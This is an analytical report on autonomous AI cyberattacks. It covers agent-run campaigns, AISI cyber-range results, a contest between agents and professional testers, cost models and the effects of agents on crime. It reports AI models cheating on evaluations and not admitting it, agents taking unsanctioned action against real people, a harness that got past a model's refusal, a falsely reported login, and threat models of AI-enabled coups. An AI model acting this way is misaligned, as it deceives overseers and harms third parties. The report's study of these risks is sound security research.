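| 1,200-website campaign, from 25 September | A Chinese-speaking hacker | The hacker chose the type of shop and countries; accounts differ on individual sites | None reported | More than 100 break-ins; data theft unconfirmed | Open control panels; replies from some victims |
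| Symantec's captured agent, summer | An unknown operator | The agent, by scanning the internet | None for up to 100,000 actions | Nothing observed | Instructions sent to a honeypot |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October | An unknown operator | Unclear | None reported | Tests for weaknesses at 19 or more organisations | An exposed server |
| exploit_agent, reported in November | An unknown operator, probably a Russian speaker | Unclear; most interest in French sites | None before an attack | Stolen data on the server, with no proven link to the agent's exploits | An exposed server |

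"None reported" is weaker than "none", because a control panel or a server can show what agents did without showing whether someone was watching and could have stopped them. The evidence that no human was in the loop is strongest for exploit_agent and Symantec's agent, where analysts could examine how the system was set up, but these cases also have the least evidence of success. The website campaign has confirmed victims but only indirect evidence that nobody approved the individual steps.

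### What "first" meant each time

Anthropic and Google have each announced firsts, but for different things. In 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign as the first reported to be orchestrated by AI. The campaign went as far as stealing data, but humans had to approve certain steps. In May 2026 Google claimed to have found the first zero-day exploit that an attacker had developed with AI. The criminals planned to carry out that attack themselves, and Google may have prevented it by finding the flaw in time. In November Google claimed that attackers had, for the first time, automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". This claim covers fewer stages of an attack than Anthropic's, but with less human involvement.

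Google's forecasts treat the fully autonomous attack as still to come, though headlines such as Otto's (2026) *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* went further. The company puts the present threat at stage five of seven. It expects simple attacks by agents to need almost no people within one to three months, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* gives three to six months for sophisticated ones.

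Even the narrower claim depends on whose discoveries count. Vanderlee called exploit_agent the first example "that we identified", but four weeks earlier NorForge had published its account of agents finding and exploiting flaws. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* mentions a still earlier campaign, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents against up to 100 companies in five days. Gambit Security revealed that campaign in September. Unlike the agents in NorForge's case, which probed live websites, exploit_agent derives its attacks from changes in published code, though a victim would hardly notice this technical difference.

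Google also sells defence products, and its short post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* recommends them after reporting the news of exploit_agent. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on the specific finding more than on the slogan in the title, though not a reason to doubt that the server existed.

### Noise, errors and careless attackers

The main weakness Google found is that these tools are noisy. They "trade stealth for velocity", according to a line from the report quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). They generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in the code they use, and Google has already written rules to detect ARTEX. Detection is a bigger problem for a spy who needs to stay inside one ministry for a year than for a criminal trying 1,200 shops, who can accept being caught at many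 of them. The models also still invent details, which makes the tools less reliable, and Google therefore expects espionage groups that depend on secrecy to use them selectively. It also expects the noise to decrease as the tools and models improve.

Most of the attacks are technically simple. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly going after known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and at a much larger scale. TrendAI likewise compares the work to looking for unlocked doors. Fagerland's control panel example shows that agents can sometimes do better than this, but he chose it because it impressed him, and about nine in ten of the attacks he followed failed.

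Failed attempts can still take up defenders' time. The developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online, most likely written by AI. They did not work, but security teams had to check them while also looking for signs of real attacks.

Three of the five cases in the table are public because an operator left a server or control panel open to the internet. The exposed Cairn panels contained passwords and access keys, some of them still valid. A group that secured its servers and used quieter tools would be much harder to find, so the known cases probably make attacks by agents look clumsier than they are.

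## What can agents do alone in controlled tests?

Researchers who run a controlled test know how many attempts failed and whether a person helped the agents, because they set the starting point, count the attempts and keep a transcript of everything the agents did. The exposed servers and control panels behind several known attacks rarely show either, though controlled tests are somewhat less realistic than those attacks.

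Transcripts matter because an agent can reach the right answer by a route the testers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, looked for this in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for a solution. The models did not reliably acknowledge this when asked afterwards. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and they know of no published result that successful cheating has inflated.

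### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network that agents can attack without harming anyone. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the range imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

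Each step depends on the one before, so an agent can master most of the techniques and still rarely finish. An agent with the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps would need that chance to be about 96 per cent to finish three runs in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.30).

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

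In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6, so the apparent doubling could be luck. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement.

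Every run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In an AISI paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that a failed run may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. They found that newer models generally achieve more with large token limits, so a low limit can hide much of the progress between generations. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

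In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It performed well below the strongest recent models, reaching step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American ones (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But it finished one run in ten, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so banning accounts would not stop an attacker who runs a private copy.

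Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. None of these four models got past the halfway point on average, and AISI could not tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

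### How long a task can an agent complete?

AISI uses a larger set of short tasks to track progress over time. Each task isolates a skill, such as taking apart a compiled program or exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the model's 80 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

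Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, meaning the model would succeed at about four in five tasks that take an expert that long, provided they resemble AISI's tasks. The figure does not describe how long the model works.

To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the revised rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold.

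Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI judged it too early to say whether a faster trend had begun. Results from two models could be an isolated jump. The test also had too few difficult tasks, with only six that take an expert eight hours or more and none longer than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so AISI could not tell at what length either model would start to fail. AISI had timed few experts on those six tasks, so the upper end of the scale is also uncertain.

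A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task kept the models comparable but lowered their scores. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The earlier trend was more robust, since its doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

Other measurements show a similar pace. Using data from the research organisation METR, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study in which Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, contains no newer estimate.

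### Agents against professional testers

AISI compares agents with the time an expert would need. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and people on the same live network, which belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They also tested six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a harness they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submission. Findings earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

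The best human scored 111.4. ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals, who scored between 25.4 and 90.0. Nine of its 11 submissions were valid. According to the paper's abstract, certain versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. But the $18 version, which used GPT-5 throughout, scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten people. The version that came second used several models and cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional.

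The harness made a large difference to GPT-5's score, which was 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a research harness called CyAgent. But on a standard set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Short puzzles therefore don't seem to measure much of what a good harness adds on a large, untidy network. The harness also affected refusals. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task, while the ARTEMIS version that used the same model for its sub-agents carried it out.

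ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel. One of the professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page. But it handled graphical interfaces badly and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. It also reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests it had more trouble working out where to look than carrying out an attack.

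The ranking is only a rough guide because it covers ten people and two ARTEMIS configurations, and the models are now old. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) ask whether off-the-shelf models now beat human testers. They cite a research prototype whose success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with newer models, a vendor's score on its own benchmark, and AISI's range. The evidence they list for 2026 includes no new contest with professionals on a live network.

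### Defenders, alarms and unclear goals

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks that the attacker has already entered. Lin and colleagues used a real university network with real security rules, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have stopped.

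*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on undefended simulated networks, and 0 to 55 per cent of the time after the researchers added defending agents. High scores on undefended networks therefore depend partly on nobody responding to the attack. The defenders were language models too, so the experiment does not show how an attacker would do against a human security team.

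Stealth has received less study. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) found that its agents left the kinds of traces that ordinary monitoring software looks for, such as repeated use of Windows scripting commands and attempts to read passwords from a computer's memory. The paper leaves measuring how often these traces would raise an alarm to later work. Google's observation that agents in real attacks are noisy suggests the problem also occurs outside the laboratory.

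Tests also give the agent a clear goal, and the builders of a range make sure it can be reached. A real intruder has to decide what is worth stealing and may find no usable way through the network. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde and Mendes (2026), of the security company Ethiack, criticise existing tests for relying on predefined goals in simplified settings. They propose scoring agents on how many genuine vulnerabilities they find in a complex target. Even a clear goal does not keep every agent within bounds. In a 2026 exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI discovered that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

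Token limits and simple harnesses make agents look weaker than they are, while having no defenders and a guaranteed attack path makes attacks look easier than they are. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### What three successes in ten are worth

A criminal who doesn't care which company the money comes from can make good use of an agent that usually fails. Suppose each attack is on a different company and independently has a 0.3 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten attacks is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Even if the chance per attack were 1 in 100, a criminal who tried 300 companies would have a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue on these grounds that an agent's failures and invented findings do little to hinder a profit-seeking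 attacker, as long as each attempt is cheap.

A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry gains nothing from breaking into other organisations. The spy can try again, but only until someone notices. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed attempt alerts the ministry, which then shuts the spy out for good. With unlimited attempts, the chance of eventually getting in is

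p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt and can keep trying until a failure raises an alarm. If failures never raise an alarm, the attacker eventually succeeds. If half of them do, the chance of eventual success falls to 46 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 30 per cent. AISI's cyber range provides an estimate of the chance of success per attempt on one undefended network, but not of how often failures raise an alarm, because setting off an alarm there has no consequences.

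The range also doesn't show what share of companies a criminal could break into, because all ten runs attacked the same network. The 2026 campaign against online shops and other websites, in which agents got into roughly one site in twelve, is a closer guide.

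## What limits attackers when skilled labour can be replaced by agents?

An attacker who gets into only one site in twelve can still make money if each attempt costs little enough. In the past, a serious attempt took hours or months of a skilled person's time, and few victims were worth that. Agents seem to have made simple break-ins far cheaper. Attackers still need computation, a way to stay hidden, and a way to turn stolen access into money, which usually involves other people.

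### Why most targets were not worth an attack

Skilled intruders are few, expensive and slow. Zhuo and colleagues cite the data theft from Equifax, an American credit bureau, which took the attackers months. A small business, such as a shop that sells bicycle parts, would not be worth that much work.

A profit-seeking attacker will make an attempt if

p × G > c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. The smallest gain worth pursuing is therefore c / p. If an attempt costs $500 and works one time in ten, the attacker needs victims worth more than $5,000 each. If the cost falls to $5, anything above $50 will do. The attacker is no more likely to succeed than before, but many more targets qualify.

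Some costs arise only once, however many victims there are. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, include them in a simple model:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − (cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit)

A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers therefore tended either to write one generic attack on very popular software and use it on all its users, or to put great effort into a single rich target such as a bank. Obscure software was often badly protected, but an exploit for it rarely earned back its cost.

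Models have begun to reduce this one-off cost too. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had two agents write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. No public exploit existed for them to copy. The agents solved most of the challenges in less than an hour, and a run that used its full allowance of 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Claude Opus 4.5.

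### The cost of 100 break-ins

In The Business Times, Fagerland estimates that the agents in the 2026 campaign against online shops and other websites used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful break-in. Those figures imply about 100 break-ins among the 1,200 sites attacked, a success rate of 8.3 per cent. Each attempt cost about $4.17, and the hacker covers the token bill if an average break-in is worth $50.

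Comparing this with human labour requires an assumed wage, and Lin and colleagues give $60 an hour for professional testers. The time a person would need for each site is a guess, so the table shows results for three values. Every row assumes the same 100 break-ins.

| Who makes the attempts | Cost per site | Cost of 1,200 attempts | Cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, on Fagerland's estimate | $4.17 | $5,000 | $50 |
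| A person, 1 hour per site | $60 | $72,000 | $720 |
| A person, 4 hours per site | $240 | $288,000 | $2,880 |
| A person, 8 hours per site | $480 | $576,000 | $5,760 |

A person paid $60 an hour would have to finish each site in about four minutes to match the agents' cost. At four hours per site, one person would need more than two years to do the work, which the agents did in about three weeks.

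All of these inputs are uncertain. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese account of the campaign, notes that NorForge had no actual usage data and that the $5,000 covers only the use of AI. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* reports that NorForge also put the average cost of a task at about $5, including failed and abandoned ones. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* attributes 1,139 attack projects to this campaign, which at $5 each comes to about $5,700. The totals agree fairly well, but both come from NorForge and probably share the same assumptions about token use.

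The price also depends on the model. In AISI's tests, a run with an expensive model cost about 70 times as much as one with a cheap model. NorForge inferred from the name of a software component that the hacker was running Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, but TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* describes the combination as very difficult to determine. The count of break-ins is also uncertain, because it relies largely on the agents' own records. If half the recorded break-ins were false, the cost per break-in would be $100.

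The assumed wage of $60 an hour could be too high or too low. Lin and colleagues paid their participants up to $200 an hour, while some criminals presumably work for much less than $60. But even at $15 an hour and one hour per site, human labour would cost $180 per break-in.

A larger problem is that the table compares agents with a person working entirely by hand. Criminals already had scanners that could cheaply check thousands of sites for known flaws, leaving a person to follow up only the promising results. Nobody has published how many of the 100 sites an ordinary scanner would have found. Uplift depends on the saving over existing tools, which could be much smaller than the table suggests.

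Attacks cost more when agents also have to choose the targets. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the AI security company Irregular tested agents on ten web-hacking challenges and calculated the expected cost of a success, including the failed attempts. That cost rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when the agents had to find and prioritise targets within a wide domain on their own. A hacker can avoid some of this expense by giving each agent one address, but then someone or something else has to compile the list.

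### Novices, experts and tailored attacks

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) defines "attack compression" as a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination effort an attacker needs for any step of an intrusion. These reductions help different people.

Agents let novices buy some of the skill an expert would have supplied. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the token allowance from 10 million to 100 million improved agents' performance by up to 59 per cent, and that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. It is less clear that novices are behind the known attacks. The hacker who targeted online shops specified preferred tactics, which suggests some knowledge of how to break into a website.

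Agents can let an expert run many operations at once. Suppose an intruder succeeds in 60 per cent of operations and has time for ten a year. If agents let them run 100 at the same success rate, successes rise from 6 to 60 a year. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of agents in cyberattacks, calls this "throughput uplift", which is close to what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift.

Agents also make it affordable to tailor attacks to individual victims. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and most attackers who use it treat all victims alike because studying each one would take too long. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do this work. As a stand-in for stolen correspondence, they used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model found blackmail material,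 including an executive's affair with another employee.

The model found more than 600 passwords in the same emails, and over 95 per cent of what it flagged was correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 per cent of what it flagged was correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was worth the extra money if an attacker could earn more than $0.40 from each stolen password, assuming that removing false results cost nothing. They considered some of their attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected prices to fall.

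Tailoring could also expose smaller victims to extortion. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model plans the attack, writes the code and composes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files. One complete run cost about $0.70 in tokens. Ransomware gangs had been concentrating on prominent targets, with average payments above $2 million, but the paper argues that automation makes smaller victims profitable too. The $0.70 covers only the computation, and a gang would still have to get into the network, collect the ransom and launder it.

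Uplift, defined as the difference between two probabilities of success, is best suited to measuring help to novices. It is zero for an expert whose success rate stays at 60 per cent while the number of victims grows tenfold. It can also miss tailored attacks, since a capable criminal could always have read one victim's emails and written a good blackmail letter, but had no reason to do so for a victim with little money. The "target uplift" of Murray and colleagues refers to larger and better-defended victims, so it does not cover a move towards smaller ones. A developer that tests only whether its model helps novices succeed could report low uplift for a model that greatly increases the amount of crime.

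### Model access and computation

An attacker who replaces people with agents needs a capable model and enough computing power to run it. Companies can restrict the strongest models and ban the accounts of people who misuse them. These controls matter most for difficult attacks. If NorForge identified the software correctly, a cheap model was enough to get into about 100 websites.

Attackers can steal computing power. In 2026 Mandiant dealt with several cases of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over someone's cloud account and run AI models at the owner's expense. According to TechRadar, the fraudulent bills exceeded $100,000 a day, and in the worst cases the losses reached $1 million before the victims regained control. At $4.17 per site, $100,000 would pay for attempts on about 24,000 websites. In one intrusion described in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More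 of the Cyberattack Workflow*, the attacker used a leaked access token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside the victim's cloud account, then tried to obtain more graphics processors.

Thieves also resell this access. Underground shops called LLM Mixers advertise it at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those rates, a run of 100 million tokens, the length AISI uses for its simulated company network, would cost $10 to $2,500. AISI paid $1.19 to $85 for such runs at ordinary prices, depending on the model, so stolen access is not always cheaper. Some buyers may be paying for a restricted model, or for an account that investigators cannot trace to them. The National CIO Review reports that marketplace prices for stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand is growing faster than supply.

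### Stealth

Agents are noisy, so an attacker who needs to stay hidden may still have to hire the skilled people that agents were supposed to replace. Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that few attackers will therefore adopt agents, and reply that phishing kits and other criminal tools were also unreliable at first but still made money at scale. This reply works for profit-seeking criminals, but not for spies with a single target.

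Careful attackers also protect their own systems, and operators in the known cases did this badly. The exposed Cairn panels showed controls for stopping projects, redirecting agents to other targets and inserting new data. NorForge did not test whether strangers could use these controls. If they could, anyone who found a panel might have ended the campaign or taken it over. An agent could presumably learn to secure a control panel, so this weakness may not last.

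### From access to money

To profit from a break-in, an attacker must still find something valuable, sell it or extort a payment, and hide the proceeds. The gain G in the formula p × G > c is what remains after those steps. Nobody has shown that the campaign against the online shops made any money.

When break-ins are cheap, the labour shortage can move to the later stage of turning them into money. If that takes an hour of human work at $60 for each successful break-in, the total cost per break-in rises from $50 to $110, and more than half of it is human labour again. A hundred break-ins would need a manageable 100 hours, but 10,000 would need several full-time employees. The experiments with Enron's emails suggest that agents can sort stolen files and write threats, so some of this labour will also become cheaper.

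Laundering is harder to automate because it depends on banks, currency exchanges and other people. Someone has to buy the stolen card numbers, and a large ransom paid in cryptocurrency has to pass through a service that will accept it. Faster agents do not make these buyers and services more willing to deal with attackers. If many attackers sell card records at once, the price will probably also fall, and some victims whom agents had made worth attacking will no longer be worth it.

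### Cheap labour for defenders

Defenders can use the same agents. The owner of an online shop could spend about $4, as the hacker did, to have an agent probe the site, then fix any flaws it found before a criminal exploited them. Some large organisations got a head start through Project Glasswing, a consortium of firms and organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic gave its members early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair flaws before such capabilities spread. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, note that another 150 organisations in 15 countries gained access in June 2026.

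Possible flaws have to be checked, which can cost far more than finding them. SC Media's *AI security's cost bottleneck isn't tokens* describes an experiment in which Contrast Security used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them would cost about $128,000 if an engineer earning $150,000 a year spent half an hour on each. On a smaller sample, three runs of the same scanner agreed on only about 17 per cent of the findings.

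Contrast sells a different kind of security product, and its estimate assumes that a person checks everything. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, had a similar but milder experience. A Mythos scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the team reduced to one minor flaw after a few hours of analysis. Curl may be an unusually hard case because people have examined its code closely for many years.

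An attacker can check a finding by trying the exploit. Defenders can do the same on a copy of their own system, which should reduce the work of checking. But they must then write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else, and get every user to install it. The August campaign against PaperCut began four days after the flaws became public, according to the security company GreyNoise, and many of the victims had presumably not yet installed a fix.

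Google's figures give no sign that defenders are ahead so far. Google recorded at least 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Better detection could partly explain the increase, and the counts do not show how many exploits involved AI. They also leave out flaws that defenders found and fixed first, which is where Project Glasswing would have its effect. Cheap labour probably affects victims differently, because a large software company has engineers who can act on an agent's findings, while a small shop that has just become worth attacking may have none.

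### Fewer accomplices

The need for skilled labour also limits crime because accomplices can refuse to take part or inform on the others. As a hypothetical example, if a gang leader has nine accomplices and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one informs is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. If agents replace seven of them, it falls to about 10 per cent. Real accomplices' decisions are not independent, since they share an interest in silence and the leader chooses them for their willingness, but a smaller group still has fewer people who can betray it.

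*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a check on political power. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and they can refuse orders. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed only the leader, a very small group could seize power without their cooperation. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of major AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup.

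The argument carries over best to large criminal operations. *Ransomware 3.0* describes traditional ransomware campaigns as needing teams of operators, custom software and resilient infrastructure. In IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'*, Fagerland takes the website campaign as a sign that one person can now do what used to require a team. However, NorForge could not tell whether the activity came from an individual or a group.

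No one can take over a country alone, but a talented hacker has always been able to break into a company without help. Agents don't remove a check on that hacker, who never needed accomplices who might refuse. They make the most difference to people who want to attack but have neither the skill to act alone nor the connections to recruit a team.

Staff at spy agencies work under legal authority and usually believe in the mission, so they seldom refuse to break into a foreign network. Replacing some of them with AI agents would mainly reduce the number of people who could leak an operation or object if it went beyond what was authorised.

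*AI-enabled coups* describes a would-be dictator who controls the AI workforce. Many cyberattackers instead rent their agents from companies that can monitor the work, refuse it and report it. These companies have some of the power that an unwilling human accomplice used to have. Anthropic used that power when it stopped the 2025 espionage campaign. An attacker who runs a private copy of a model, or uses access stolen from someone else, can avoid much of this oversight.

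Criminals who attack for money still need other people after the break-in, including buyers for stolen data and money launderers. Any of these people can inform on the attacker, and the police can pose as one of them. Spies and saboteurs with nothing to sell do not face that risk.

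## Does autonomous attack require general competence?

When a person connects the steps of an attack, the AI system only has to supply useful information, so an argument about misuse requires few assumptions about what the system can do. An argument about autonomous attack, in which no person guides the steps once the attack has begun, appears to require much stronger assumptions.

### The argument

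1. An attack needs technical knowledge and also judgement, which includes planning, choosing the next step and recovering from errors.
2. When AI assists a human attacker, the human can supply the judgement, so the AI needs only narrow knowledge.
3. In an autonomous attack, no human supplies judgement along the way.
4. The AI system must therefore supply it.
5. Planning and recovering from errors are general abilities, useful for many tasks besides hacking.
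6. An autonomous attacker therefore needs general competence.
7. So anyone who warns of autonomous attacks relies on a premise about general ability that older misuse arguments did not need.

This is awkward for people who worry about misuse but doubt that AI is anywhere near general intelligence. They could hold both views comfortably while AI only gave advice.

The argument has two weak points. A person might do all the planning before the attack starts, so that none is needed during it. The ability to plan an intrusion might also be specific to intrusions, as a chess program's ability to plan is specific to chess.

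### General ability and hacking scores

In their February 2026 report, Liu and colleagues describe a strong correlation between general reasoning and success at capture-the-flag puzzles. They only summarize this finding, which seems to rest on an experiment they published in July 2025. In it, they gave 18 models the 40 puzzles of a test called CyBench. The models included OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and several small open-weight models. Three models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Of the 840 attempts, 90 succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 puzzles.

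Liu and colleagues plot success against an overall capability score, but half of that score comes from tests of cybersecurity and IT knowledge, so the plot does not isolate general ability. The correlations below, calculated from their separate published scores for all 21 settings, allow a cleaner comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

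| Test | What it measures | Correlation with puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Everyday assistant tasks that involve browsing, files and code | 0.89 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.85 |
| OpsEval | Knowledge of IT operations | 0.80 |
| SecEval | Cybersecurity knowledge | 0.66 |
| CyberMetric | Cybersecurity knowledge | 0.64 |
| SecBench | Cybersecurity knowledge | 0.40 |

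Both general tests correlate more strongly with hacking success than any of the four specialised ones. GAIA has the strongest correlation, and it is the only test in the table that requires a model to use tools. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because most models scored between 85 and 95 per cent on CyberMetric and SecBench, and such a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations.

Switching on a model's reasoning mode changes how it uses its knowledge but not what it has learned, which allows a further check. Qwen-3-32b solved 2 puzzles without reasoning and 7 with it, while its CyberMetric score barely moved, from 88.8 to 88.4. This suggests that reasoning itself helps, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only one puzzle and each model tried each puzzle only once. Reasoning also lowered Qwen-3-32b's GAIA score from 33.9 to 26.1.

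Other research gives a reason to expect such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to 156 models and ten tests, and attributes 75 per cent of the variation to a single factor. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that this combination, called the first component, accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variation among leading models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds a share of 90 per cent on five tests, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human intelligence tests.

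These figures do not prove that one underlying ability drives all the scores. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, and most learn from overlapping data, so their scores would rise together even without one. Krakauer finds that the shared component weakened from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived, though the later group contains only four models. His tests cover knowledge, mathematics and coding, but not hacking.

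The samples also consist almost entirely of general-purpose models, so we can't tell from them how well a specialised one would do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes a warning from the research organisation Epoch AI that narrow models may score low on its general index "despite being very capable within their domain". Even general-purpose models are better at some tasks than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single number predicts most scores well, but that Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Weak vision would make little difference to an attacker.

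### Long plans and mistakes

In the 2025 experiment, agents rarely recovered from a wrong first answer. They could submit three answers to each puzzle, but 83 of the 90 successes came on the first submission.

For the February 2026 report, Liu and colleagues ran newer models through their 32 simulated environments and published scores for ten, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1. It scored 0.59 when it had one vulnerable machine to attack, 0.37 in environments with several machines, usually a mix of vulnerable and secure ones, and 0.13 when it had to use one machine to reach the next. No agent completed the hardest attack, which ran through two connected networks. Some took control of the first machine but then failed to use what they found there or lost track of the objective.

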